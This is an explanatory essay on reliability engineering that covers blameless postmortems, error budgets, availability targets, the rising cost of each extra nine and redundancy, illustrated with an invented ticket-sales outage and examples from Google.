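# Blameless postmortems and accepted residual risk in reliability engineering, and their use in AI development

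## Terms and origins of reliability engineering

Reliability engineering studies how and how often systems fail, and looks for ways to make failures rarer, shorter or less harmful. Many engineers in the field decide in advance how much failure they will tolerate, since a system that never fails is usually impossible or far too expensive. After a failure, they also write a review that looks for the conditions that led to it and does not punish the people involved, so that those people will report the next one. Companies that run large websites follow both practices, and airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators have their own versions. Whether either practice suits artificial intelligence (AI) development is a newer and less settled question.

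An invented example shows where the two practices apply. An engineer at a company that sells train tickets online changes one line in a settings file and enters the wrong value for how long the site keeps stored copies of the timetable. Every server loads the new value within a minute, searches start returning errors, and eighteen minutes pass before a colleague finds the cause and restores the old file. Nobody is harmed, but a few thousand people cannot buy tickets, and some of them go to a competitor. Real outages are much like this. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a change to how YouTube stored copies of its data. The engineers were fairly sure the change was harmless, but it crippled the service for 13 minutes.

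The ticket company now has to decide how much of this to accept. It could require two reviewers for every change and release each change to one percent of the servers first, which would catch more of the bad changes but slow down all of the good ones. Or it could accept eighteen minutes a month in exchange for being able to improve the site every day. It also has to decide what to do about the engineer, whose manager can either reprimand her or find out how a one-line mistake could reach every server in a minute, and fix that.

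### The basic terms

Availability is the share of time a service is usable, or the share of valid requests it answers correctly. A thirty-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the ticket site was available for 99.96% of the month if it had no other outages. The share of requests answered correctly would be lower if the outage fell in the evening rush, when more people were searching.

Reliability, strictly speaking, is something else. Google's *Preface* to *Site Reliability Engineering*, the 2016 book in which the company described its methods to outsiders, adopts a standard definition: the probability that a system will perform a required function without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated period. A service that drops out for one second in every hour is available 99.97% of the time, yet it never gets through a full hour without failing. A machine that runs for a year and then spends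 a month in the repair shop has the opposite profile. Two averages connect the quantities, the time a system runs before it fails and the time it takes to repair:

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

The machine's availability is 12/13, or about 92%. People who run web services often use "reliability" to mean both reliability and availability, which causes little confusion as long as it is clear which number they are discussing.

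The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss (*Engineering a Safer World*, 2016). The standard vocabulary for computing systems includes a similar idea. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call a system dependable if it can avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe "than is acceptable" (*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, 2004). No measurement can settle what is acceptable, so under both definitions somebody has to decide that, and for whom.

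They accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once protective measures are in place. Suppose the ticket company adds a second reviewer and a gradual release. Two people can still overlook the same mistake, and one percent of customers will then encounter it before anyone notices. The company can spend more to reduce the remaining risk, or accept it.

An incident is an unplanned event that disrupts a service or does harm. A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, though some industries count near misses as a kind of incident. Walcer and colleagues mention a near miss at Google, where an engineer who had just submitted a dangerous change unplugged the desktop computer before the change could spread. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish between a fault (the cause of trouble), an error (a wrong state inside the system) and a failure (wrong service to the user).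 Near misses are common because many errors never become failures. If someone reports a near miss, it can teach engineers much of what an outage would have taught them, without the disruption.

The preface to Google's book gives an example from the Apollo program. Margaret Hamilton, who worked on the flight software, brought her young daughter to the laboratory, and the girl crashed a simulated mission by selecting a prelaunch program in mid-flight. Hamilton asked for a software check to prevent this. Her superiors at NASA thought it unnecessary because trained astronauts would not make such a mistake, so she put a warning in the documentation instead. On the next mission, Apollo 8, the astronaut Jim Lovell selected the same program and erased the spacecraft's navigation data. According to Google, the warning was invaluable to the people who worked out how to restore the data, and NASA approved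 the software check shortly afterwards.

A postmortem is a written review of an incident that covers what happened, its effects, its causes and the work that should follow. Google's *Introduction* to the same book calls for one after every significant incident, including those that set off no alarm. It describes postmortems of incidents without alarms as more valuable because they probably point to a gap in the monitoring. A blameless postmortem looks for the conditions behind people's actions and does not indict or punish the people involved.

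### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Leveson begins by arguing that reliability and safety are different properties, though engineers and managers often treat them as one. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed during its descent. Its landing legs normally produced brief false signals when they unfolded, and their designers expected this. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had touched down, so the onboard software shut off the engines too early. No component failed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the spacecraft was lost because nobody had thought through how the two would interact.

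Fail-safe design aims to keep a system safe even when it is unreliable, by making it fall into a harmless state when it breaks. For example, a railway signal can be designed to turn red whenever its wiring breaks. If the wiring is poor, the signal will be unreliable and stop trains for no reason several times a week, but none of these failures will cause a collision.

Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her examples support this, though in many systems a failed part is what hurts people, as when a pacemaker stops.

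The distinction limits where the methods of web companies apply. A footnote in the preface to Google's book restricts its scope to websites and similar services, and excludes software for nuclear power plants, aircraft, medical equipment and other safety-critical systems. The book was written mostly with failures in mind that users can wait out.

### How site reliability engineering began

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the discipline of running services with the methods of software engineering. It began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss joined the company and took charge of a "Production Team" of seven engineers. The "site" in the name was google.com. Sloss writes in the introduction to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* that he had only ever worked as a software engineer, and that he designed the group the way a software engineer would.

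He was trying to end a conflict between developers, who wrote the software, and operators, who kept it running and got called at night when it broke. Companies had usually split the work this way. Developers wanted to launch new features, but Google traces roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so every launch risked a failure while operators were on duty. Operators responded with launch reviews, checklists that could contain a test for every problem that had ever caused an outage. Developers got around the reviews by holding fewer "launches" and making more "incremental updates" and "flag flips" (a flag flip switches on code that is already installed). In effect, each side was hiding the size of its risks from the other or exaggerating them.

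Treynor Sloss staffed operations with people who could write software, and capped their manual work at half their time so that they could automate the rest. He also replaced the goal of zero outages with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that developers may use up on risky launches. In an interview with Murphy, published as *In Conversation*, he explained that as long as the service stayed above its target, the reliability engineers had no need to judge the developers' choices, so there was "no need for an adversarial relationship or information hiding". He had not foreseen that developers would also begin to police one another, because one team's careless release could use up the budget and block another team's launch. This is the founder's view of his own system, so it is good evidence of what he intended but weaker evidence of how well the scheme works elsewhere.

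The vocabulary reached other companies largely through the 2016 book. In *The SRE book turns 6!*, Beyer (2022) calls it a bestseller, and Google followed it with two more volumes and put all three online for free. The first of the later volumes, O'Reilly's *The Site Reliability Workbook*, includes accounts from Evernote, The Home Depot and The New York Times of what did and did not work for them, so by 2018 the terms were in use at a retailer and a newspaper as well as at software firms.

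A second edition of *Site Reliability Engineering* is due in late 2026. The publisher's page for Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, lists it for October, while a distributor's entry for O'Reilly's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2026) and the bookseller Barnes & Noble list it for November 3. Google describes the text as completely rewritten, with new material on the impact of AI. It also has a chapter on safety engineering, which covers major outages in which no component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them. This is close to Leveson's point about the Mars lander, and it suggests that Google's engineers no longer see component failure as their only problem.

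### Why a tolerated failure rate depends on reporting

The introduction to Google's book calls an outage "an expected part of the process of innovation" and prescribes blameless postmortems. The two practices are connected in practical terms because a company can only keep to a tolerated rate of failure if it knows the actual rate.

Suppose the ticket company tolerates forty minutes of disruption a month. It actually has sixty, but engineers who fear for their jobs have been repairing their own mistakes without telling anyone, so its records show only ten. The managers think they have half an hour to spare, so they approve riskier changes. They would have been better off with no target, because the false record encouraged them to speed up.

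Web services are partly protected from this because software counts failed requests, and an engineer cannot easily conceal an outage that thousands of customers have seen. But a request counter does not record what the engineer believed when she changed the line, or that two colleagues had nearly made the same mistake earlier, since near misses cause no failed requests. A company depends on what people are willing to report for this information, especially where failures are hard to count by machine.

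The error budget has a mixed effect on that willingness. A team within its budget has one less reason to hide a failure, since it has done nothing wrong by failing. But a team that has nearly used up its budget and wants to launch next week has a reason to hide its latest incident, which would count against the budget.

Blame can also end an inquiry too soon, even when everyone knows about the event. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and took the control cables with it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had feared this kind of failure and taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines, and he landed safely. According to Leveson, government investigators and a subcontractor's engineers all recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the incident entirely on the baggage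 handler who had closed the door, and made only a fix to stop handlers from forcing it shut. Yet the door could look closed when it was not, and the cockpit warning could fail. In March 1974 the same thing happened to a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. A redesign would presumably have cost the manufacturer much more than the fix, so blame may have been the excuse rather than the reason, but either way it let the company end its inquiry at the baggage handler's error.

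Reviews also take time, so a team can only keep up with them if failures are infrequent enough. Google aims for no more than two events per on-call shift of eight to twelve hours, so that the engineer has time to handle each one properly, restore the service and write the postmortem. A team that regularly gets more than two stops learning from them, even if its managers are forgiving.

Still, a company can adopt either practice without the other. It could accept forty minutes of disruption a month and fire whoever caused any disruption beyond that. It could also run blameless reviews while aiming for no failures at all. Treynor Sloss holds that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, but names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A pacemaker manufacturer could set that target and review each failure without blaming the technician who assembled the device. It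 would have good reason to avoid blame, because a technician who expects to be dismissed is unlikely to report a faulty solder joint.

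## Availability targets and error budgets

To decide whether eighteen minutes of errors is too much, the ticket company has to settle what counts as an error and how many errors it will tolerate. Engineers use three similar-sounding terms for this and often confuse them.

### Indicators, objectives and agreements

A service level indicator (SLI) is a measurement of a service's performance, such as the share of searches that return a timetable. A service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for that measurement, for example 99.9% of searches over four weeks. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract under which the company owes its customers something, usually a refund, if it misses a target. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book, distinguishes objectives from agreements by what happens when the service misses the target. If nobody has agreed on a consequence,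 the target is almost certainly an objective. Google Search, for instance, has no agreement with the public, although an outage still costs Google advertising revenue.

Companies usually promise customers less availability than they aim for. In an example from Google Cloud, a company promises 99.9% availability over a month and sets an internal target of 99.95%. In a thirty-day month, it would miss its internal target after about 22 minutes of downtime and owe customers money after about 43. In *Nines are Not Enough*, Mogul and Wilkes (2019) complain that cloud providers' objectives serve more to defend against unusual cases than to define normal behavior. Customers therefore cannot learn much from these objectives about how a service performs on an ordinary day.

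Choosing an indicator takes as much care as setting its target. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of its 2018 workbook, recommends dividing the number of good events by the number of all events, so that every indicator runs from 0% to 100%. The team must also decide where to count. If the ticket company counts searches in its server logs, it will miss every search that never reached a server. It could count them in the customer's browser instead, but it would have to build and maintain another system to collect the results.

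Even careful measurements of availability can miss problems. *Thinking about Availability in Large Service Infrastructures* (Mogul, Isaacs and Welch, 2017) describes a router in Google's network that wrongly reported a lightly used link as completely full. Other software throttled the traffic in response, and some servers were at risk of losing their connection while every service involved still counted as available.

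### Two ways to calculate availability

Engineers calculate availability either from time or from requests:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

availability = successful requests / all requests

A year has 525,600 minutes. A target of 99.99% leaves one ten-thousandth of them for failure, which is 52.56 minutes. By the other formula, a service that receives 2.5 million requests in a day can fail 250 of them and still meet a daily target of 99.99%. Each additional nine cuts the allowance to a tenth:

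| Target | Downtime in a year | Downtime in 30 days | Failures per million requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 52.56 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 100 |
| 99.999% | 5.26 minutes | 26 seconds | 10 |

Google mostly measures availability by counting requests rather than downtime. Its services run in many places at once, so some part of them is nearly always working, and measuring downtime would require someone to decide when a partly broken service is "down". *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) shows how arbitrary that decision can be. The contract for G Suite, Google's set of office programs, counted downtime only when the error rate for users rose above 5%. An error rate of 5.1% therefore counted the same as one of 99%, and a rate just under 5% did not count.

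Counting requests has its own problems because traffic changes during an outage. Some people give up and stop sending requests, which makes the outage look smaller. Programs may retry many times a second, which makes it look larger.

### The case against a 100% target

Google's engineers give several reasons for Treynor Sloss's view that 100% is the wrong target, and some are stronger than others.

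One reason to accept some failures is that users cannot notice very small differences in reliability. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, says that someone with a 99% reliable phone cannot tell a 99.99% reliable service from a 99.999% one. Out of 10,000 requests, the phone loses about 100, while the first service loses about one more and the second an average of 0.1. Google also measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%, so users cannot distinguish a service's errors from their provider's if the service fails less often than that.

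This works well for errors scattered over the year, but badly for 52 straight minutes of errors on a Friday evening, which users would not mistake for a weak phone signal. It also depends on how reliable the customer's connection is. If the provider loses only 0.01% of requests, a 99.9% reliable site fails ten times as often as the connection, and the customer may well notice.

An unreliable layer does not always limit what users experience, since software can often retry a request or switch to another machine. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) collected failure reports from users and operators of cloud services, websites and online games, and found that the services people use directly failed less often than the infrastructure underneath. Many "users" are also other programs in the same data center, whose requests don't pass through a phone. Google makes the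 machines that first receive its customers' requests extremely reliable, because a request that fails there is lost. The unreliability of phones and networks therefore justifies stopping at some number of nines for a consumer website, but it does not justify a careless target and has little bearing on infrastructure.

Google also argues that a team trying to stay at 100% availability could never update anything, because changes cause failures. Even if Google is right that changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, a team that stopped all changes would still have the other 30%. It would also go without security patches and replacement hardware, and would probably see more failures after a while.

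Stopping change also carries a risk, because according to Google, the service stagnates until its customers leave. How quickly that happens depends on the service. An online archive of old timetables could go years without new features and lose no users. When Google bought YouTube in 2006, it gave the site a lower availability target than its business products, because YouTube was still growing and changing quickly and new features mattered more.

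But pausing releases can cause failures as well as delay. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) says that when Google stops releases over an event like Black Friday, its engineers expect an unusually bad week afterwards, because all the waiting changes reach users together. This is a stronger argument against long freezes than the worry about stagnation, since it applies even to a company that cares only about reliability.

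Finally, Google argues that 100% availability is unattainable because there is always some chance that several components will fail at once. That is hard to dispute, but an unattainable target can still be useful, as when a city aims for no road deaths without expecting to get there. However, engineers with a 100% target never reach a point where they have done enough, so they spend all their time reacting to the latest failure.

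Together, these reasons make a good case that an ordinary website should aim for less than 100% availability, but they don't determine how much less. Google leaves that decision to the people in charge of each product, who have to consider what users expect, what competitors offer, whether customers pay, and how steeply the cost rises with each additional nine.

### The error budget as a control loop

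An error budget turns the target into a rule for when to release new software. In Google's version, product managers set the SLO for the quarter and monitoring software measures what the service achieves. The budget is the gap between 100% and the target, and each failure uses up some of it. Developers can release until the budget runs out. The team then stops releases and works on testing and making the system more resilient.

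Under this policy, releases continue as normal until the error budget is spent, then stop. Google acknowledges that subtler responses work better, such as slowing releases when the budget is running low.

The loop needs someone who owns the target and has the power to trade new features against reliability; in a small company this may be the chief technology officer. Google also wants three groups to agree in advance. Product managers must accept that performance below the target is bad enough to justify engineers' time. Developers must accept that they will take fewer risks when the budget runs out. The engineers who run the service must believe they can meet the target without exhausting themselves. Google admits that the scheme depends on reliability engineers having the power to stop a launch.

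### One quarter at the ticket company

Suppose the ticket company sets a target of 99.9% for the first quarter and receives 30 million requests in those 90 days. Its error budget is 0.1% of those requests, or 30,000 failures.

About 2,000 requests fail every month for minor reasons that nobody investigates, and these failures will use up a fifth of the error budget by the end of March. This is a modest share; *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) assumes a service that loses half its budget this way.

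On January 14 the engineer changes her line in the settings file. The outage lasts eighteen minutes in the evening rush, and 12,000 requests fail, which is 40% of the quarter's budget. If the company had counted minutes of downtime instead, the same outage would have used only 14% of a 129.6-minute budget, but that measure would have reflected customers' experience less closely.

In February a faulty release causes another 9,000 failures. By the end of the month the company has used 25,000 of its 30,000 allowed failures, leaving 5,000 for March. The developers can still release, but they have a reason to make their next releases smaller and test them longer, because another mistake that size would block further launches.

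Then on March 10 a network fault in the data center causes 4,500 failures. These and the 600 minor failures of early March bring the total to 30,100, and releases stop for the remaining three weeks. The company ends the quarter with 31,500 failures and an availability of 99.895%. On April 1 the count returns to zero and the developers can release again.

Customers do not forget an outage when the quarter ends and the budget resets. Hilton and colleagues therefore recommend a rolling window, which always covers the most recent thirty days or so. Here, thirty days of traffic is 10 million requests, with an error budget of 10,000, so the January outage alone would have stopped releases for about a month. The company would have frozen releases in January instead of March.

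A company may not accept a month without releases. Hilton and colleagues list some alternatives. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features could spend half its time on reliability until it is back within its error budget. It could pay for extra capacity, if a shortage of capacity caused the problem. Or it could put one person in charge of finding out what used up the budget, provided the company has promised beforehand to act on the findings.

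They also describe a "silver bullet", a strictly limited right for product managers to launch one critical feature during a freeze. Anyone who uses it must treat that as a failure and write a postmortem on how it became necessary.

### The terms of a published policy

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a full set of rules for an imaginary mobile game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes except fixes for security issues and the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target.

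The developers' work during the freeze depends on the cause. If a bug in their code or a mistake in their procedures used up the budget, they must work on reliability. If a company-wide network problem used it up, they may keep building features, though they still cannot release them. The same applies if another team's service failed and that team has frozen its own releases, or if the errors affected no real users. The team must also work on reliability if errors that should have counted were left out and would have caused the service to miss its target. This reduces the incentive to undercount errors.

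The policy also requires a postmortem for any incident that uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, with at least one follow-up task of the highest priority. The January outage at the ticket company would easily exceed that threshold. The engineer might find this review easier to accept than one her manager had ordered in anger, because the same threshold would have applied whoever had edited the file. Thurgood states that the policy is not a punishment for missing a target and that halting change is undesirable. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or about what to do next.

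Engineers disagree about whether a team should freeze releases after a failure it did not cause. The ticket company's developers did not cause the network fault in March, so a freeze may seem unfair to them, but their customers do not care whose fault it was. Google describes both views and notes that a freeze makes users happier because it reduces the chance of another outage soon after the last one.

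### Chubby and the danger of doing too well

Google treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum. Its engineers want to exceed a 99.99% target, but not by much, because a team with plenty of unused error budget could have released more features or spent less on machines. Another reason is that people come to rely on the availability they actually get, which Google learned from a system called Chubby.

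Chubby is a lock service, which lets programs on many machines agree on which of them is in charge of a task. Google's programs also use it to look up one another's addresses. It was very reliable. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a 2006 paper, lists 61 outages in a sample equivalent to one installation running for 700 days. Of these, 52 lasted less than thirty seconds and hardly affected most programs.

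Developers responded by treating Chubby as if it could never fail. In one case, they built a system of several hundred machines that began a recovery procedure lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby switched to a new main server, a switch that normally takes seconds. This made a small failure last about a hundred times as long and affect about a hundred times as many machines. At the time, Google tried to prevent such problems by reviewing teams' plans, supplying software that shielded programs from short outages, and using each Chubby postmortem to make other systems less sensitive to the next outage.

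That was evidently not enough, because Google later began to switch Chubby off on purpose. The worldwide version of the service was down so rarely that teams kept building on it without any fallback, and each real failure caused outages visible to the public. So if no real failure has brought its availability down to the target in a quarter, the engineers cause an outage themselves. Teams that have started to depend on it too heavily find out soon afterward, when there are fewer systems to repair and the people who can restore Chubby are ready.

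This trade-off is sensible for a service whose users are colleagues. It would be harder to defend for the ticket company, because its customers would miss trains and have no way to apply the lesson. Google also mentions gentler methods, such as limiting some requests or designing a system so that it does not run faster when few people are using it.

### Objections to budgeting by percentage

A single availability percentage can hide failures that affect only a few users. Suppose every search for one small station fails, and those searches make up 0.05% of the total. The ticket company still meets its 99.9% target, yet nobody in that town can buy a ticket. Nolan (2020), a reliability engineer who describes herself as something of an SLO skeptic, points to this problem in *Book Review Implementing Service Level Objectives*, both for services with little traffic and for those where errors fall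 mostly on a few customers. She recommends that a new team start with a weekly meeting about how the service is running, and set targets once its members understand the system better.

Hauer and colleagues found the same distortion in Google's own data. In one large group of users, 1% of them produced 62% of all the requests and other events, so the success rate mostly described what happened to that 1%. Their remedy is to add up time for each user separately:

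user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

Under the user uptime measure, the time between two requests from the same person counts as uptime if the earlier request succeeded and as downtime if it failed. Long gaps are excluded because someone on holiday, for example, doesn't know whether the service is working. Google took about a year to introduce the measure across G Suite, mostly because its engineers had to decide which operations mattered to users. Pinterest also adopted it after finding that success rates poorly reflected its users' experience (Mukherji, 2021, *User Uptime in Practice*).

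User-uptime keeps heavy users from dominating the result, but it is still an average. If one customer in a thousand can never log in and the rest have no trouble, user-uptime will be about 99.9%. To find that customer, a company has to check customers individually, or at least set separate targets for separate groups.

A more awkward objection is that a team can loosen its target when it wants to launch something. Google openly presents this as an advantage. A team that struggles to release new features may choose a lower SLO and get a larger error budget. The reply is that the target is only an estimate of what users need. If a service misses its target for months and its customers are still satisfied, the target was probably too strict. Google also asks teams to record who approved each target, when, and on what evidence, so that nobody can change it quietly.

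I would be easy to accept this reply if customers always made their dissatisfaction known.

But Google warns that unhappy users may stay only because they have no alternative, and may leave as soon as a competitor appears. The reply is also weaker when the team loosens the target in the same week its budget runs out. A target doesn't restrain the team if they can loosen it whenever it gets in the way, so the ticket company would do better to change its targets only on review dates set in advance.

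The budget also counts one long outage the same as many short failures of equal total length. Hauer and colleagues compare a service that fails for ten seconds at the start of every hour with one that fails for six hours at peak time once a quarter. Both are down for six hours in ninety days. The researchers regard the short failures as a minor nuisance, since people can try again, and the long one as a major outage in which users lose most of a working day.

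Google's workbook reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to a footnote in *Implementing SLOs*, a single four-hour outage every thirty days would probably leave fewer users unhappy than four one-hour outages, which in turn would leave fewer unhappy than a constant trickle of errors. The two views are compatible if Google's is about how many people are annoyed and the other is about how badly each person is affected. A long outage hurts only those who need the service then, but it may hurt them badly. For a ticket company, severity probably matters more, because a customer whose first click fails can try again and still catch the train.

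Hauer and colleagues deal with this by calculating availability over windows of every length, from a minute to a quarter, and recording the worst result for each length. If the ticket site is completely down for eighteen minutes in a month and otherwise works, its worst minute scores 0%, its worst hour 70%, its worst day 98.75% and the whole month 99.96%. If the same amount of failure were spread evenly, every window would score about 99.96%. They applied the method to two Google products with identical monthly scores. A single four-hour episode accounted for most of the downtime at Hangouts, a messaging service, while Drive, which stores files, had short failures all month. Drive's engineers could expect these failures to recur every month until they fixed the cause.

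A good availability record is weak evidence about future outages. Mogul and colleagues write that in a system close to 99.9999% availability, almost every outage is of a new kind, and that Google's networks had at least 103 outages of previously unknown kinds in two years. If a team has most of its error budget left, little has gone wrong lately. That is a reason to take ordinary risks, but not to assume that the next failure will be small.

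An error budget only makes sense for failures that a company can add up and compare. Google gives the example of an address book that sometimes fails to load profile pictures and sometimes shows one user's private contacts to another. Each failure might count as one bad response. Yet engineers would look for a fix for the missing pictures while the service kept running, whereas Google would consider it appropriate to shut down the whole service over the leaked contacts. A team could not sensibly allow a set number of such leaks each quarter in exchange for faster launches.

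## What each further step in reliability costs

How far below 100% a company should set its reliability target depends largely on the cost of adding another nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%. The company has to pay for spare equipment, so that one machine can fail without stopping the service, and for engineers' time, which then can't be spent on features for customers. It also has to pay for proof that the service meets its target. A website can get this proof almost for free by counting failed requests, but for the software that flies an aircraft, it may be impossible to get on any budget.

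### What one more nine is worth

Google gives the example of a service that earns $1 million, with every request worth the same. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% lets it answer another 0.09% of requests:

$1 million × 0.0009 = $900

If a service earns $1 million, raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900, so the company should make the improvement if it costs less than that. By the same calculation, going from 99.99% to 99.999% is worth $90, and a service that never failed would earn $1,000 more than one at 99.9%. Since $900 pays for perhaps a day or two of an engineer's time, a service this small should probably stay at 99.9%. A service that earned $1 billion could spend up to $900,000 on the step from 99.9% to 99.99%.

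The calculation assumes that a failed request costs the company only the revenue from that request. This overstates the loss when a customer tries again a minute later and buys the ticket, and understates it when the customer moves to a competitor and never returns. Google lists lost trust, damage to reputation and bad press among the effects of failure, but finds some of these very hard to measure and mostly tracks unplanned downtime instead.

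The calculation also leaves out harm to other people. If a passenger cannot buy a ticket and misses a job interview, she may lose far more than the company would have earned from her, and none of her loss appears in its accounts. A company that relies on it will therefore spend too little on reliability whenever its failures mostly hurt others.

### How fast the cost rises

Google also claims that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. It bases this on experience and gives no data, so the figure is best read as a practitioner's warning. The closest thing to a measurement in the same chapter is a cost comparison between two versions of Bigtable, a storage system that Google runs. The version that serves users directly costs perhaps two to ten times as much as the version for overnight analysis, which has less spare capacity. Some of the extra money pays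 for speed rather than reliability.

There is better data on how much testing it takes to find faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analyzed failures recorded while engineers tested and repaired a command and control system. After 6,380 units of running time, they estimated that the program would run for 289 units before its next failure. After 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Making the program 3.6 times as reliable had therefore taken almost twelve times as much testing. If the same relationship continued, a tenfold improvement would take roughly eighty times as much. This is close to Google's figure, though it extrapolates from a single program and counts testing time rather than money.

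Returns diminish because engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the faults that rarely cause any. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these improves reliability very little, and the repair may introduce a new fault. In some large systems, engineers eventually reached a point where another repair was as likely to make the program worse as better.

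More recent work on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, found an even steeper rise. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 open-source programs. They did not run thousands of machines, but estimated the effect of adding machines by rescaling the times recorded in ordinary runs, as if the inputs had arrived faster and the machines had lost no time coordinating. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs. But to find one more bug in the same time, a tester might have to double the number of machines, and double it again for the next bug.

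*UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges this result. In its experiments, well-organized parallel testing sped up the search by more than the proportional increase in machines, even after accounting for coordination overhead. But unless that advantage grew enormously with scale, new bugs would still take much more machine time to find as testing continued. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment by Liyanage and colleagues in which the amount of code the tests reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, which fits the pattern Böhme and Falk describe.

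Besides finding faults, a company can gain a nine by recovering from them faster. Software that automatically restored the ticket company's old settings file within two minutes would have cut its eighteen-minute outage by almost 90% without preventing any mistakes. A company that has not yet sped up its recovery in this way may find its next nine fairly cheap, whatever the last one cost.

### Components in series and in parallel

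The cost of a nine also depends on how the parts of a system fit together. Suppose a ticket search needs ten components, such as a network link, a login service and a timetable database, and fails if any of them is down. Engineers say that such components are in series. If each is available 99.99% of the time and they fail independently, the search works only when all ten do:

0.9999^10 ≈ 0.9990

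A service that depends on ten components, each available 99.99% of the time, is therefore available only about 99.9% of the time. To bring the whole search up to 99.99%, the company would have to raise every component to about 99.999%, which means paying for an extra nine in all ten. Making some components optional would often be cheaper. If the seat map fails, for example, the site could still sell tickets without a choice of seat.

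Components in parallel have the opposite effect. If the company runs two servers and either can do the whole job, the site goes down only when both are down. If each server is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the pair is available 99.99% of the time. A third server would bring this to 99.9999%. If this calculation held in practice, each extra server would add two nines at the same price, and very high reliability would be cheap.

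In practice, servers often fail together. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once, as the ticket company's faulty settings file did. Suppose a tenth of each server's downtime has a cause that takes down both servers, and the rest is independent:

chance that both are down = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00108

Availability is now about 99.89%, and expected downtime is nine and a half hours a year instead of 53 minutes. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause. If that cause would also take down a third server, buying one would reduce downtime only to about 8.8 hours. The company would do better to spend the money on releasing changes to one server at a time.

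Connected failures are common in Google's storage systems. Ford, Labelle and colleagues (2010), in *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, followed dozens of groups of 1,000 to 7,000 storage servers for a year. They counted failures as a burst if each began within two minutes of the one before, and 37% of all failures belonged to a burst of at least two servers. An unrelated failure had only an 8% chance of landing in a burst by coincidence, so they are confident that most of the failures in bursts were connected.

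The 37% cannot simply replace the tenth in the calculation above, because a burst may affect a few dozen servers out of thousands, and two servers in different places will usually not both be among them. Location matters a great deal, since the servers were all in different racks in only 3% of the bursts of ten or more servers. Machines in one rack may share a network switch or power cable, so a company can gain much of the benefit of redundancy by putting its copies in different racks.

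Ford and colleagues also found that planned restarts caused about six times as much downtime as unplanned ones, and that better settings for copying and restoring data improved availability more than better hardware would have. Improvements of this kind are cheap, which is another reason to doubt that every step must cost a hundred times as much as the last.

Duplication helps less with software, because two copies of a program contain the same bugs. One proposed solution has separate teams write different programs from the same specification, then decides each answer by a vote among the programs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often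 than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Separately written versions of a program do improve reliability, but by much less than you would predict by multiplying their failure rates. One reason is that different programmers make similar mistakes. Another, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the next is more likely to fail too.

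### The cost of proof

A company may have built a system that is reliable enough and still be unable to show it. Suppose each trial of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

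Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that its risk is below 3%.

A website can meet the rule quickly. The ticket company receives 10 million requests a month, so it handles 30,000 in about two hours. If requests were independent trials, 30,000 without a failure would be enough to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. But requests made in the same minute tend to succeed or fail together, and two quiet hours reveal little about a Friday evening. Even so, the company can find out how reliable its site is in a few months.

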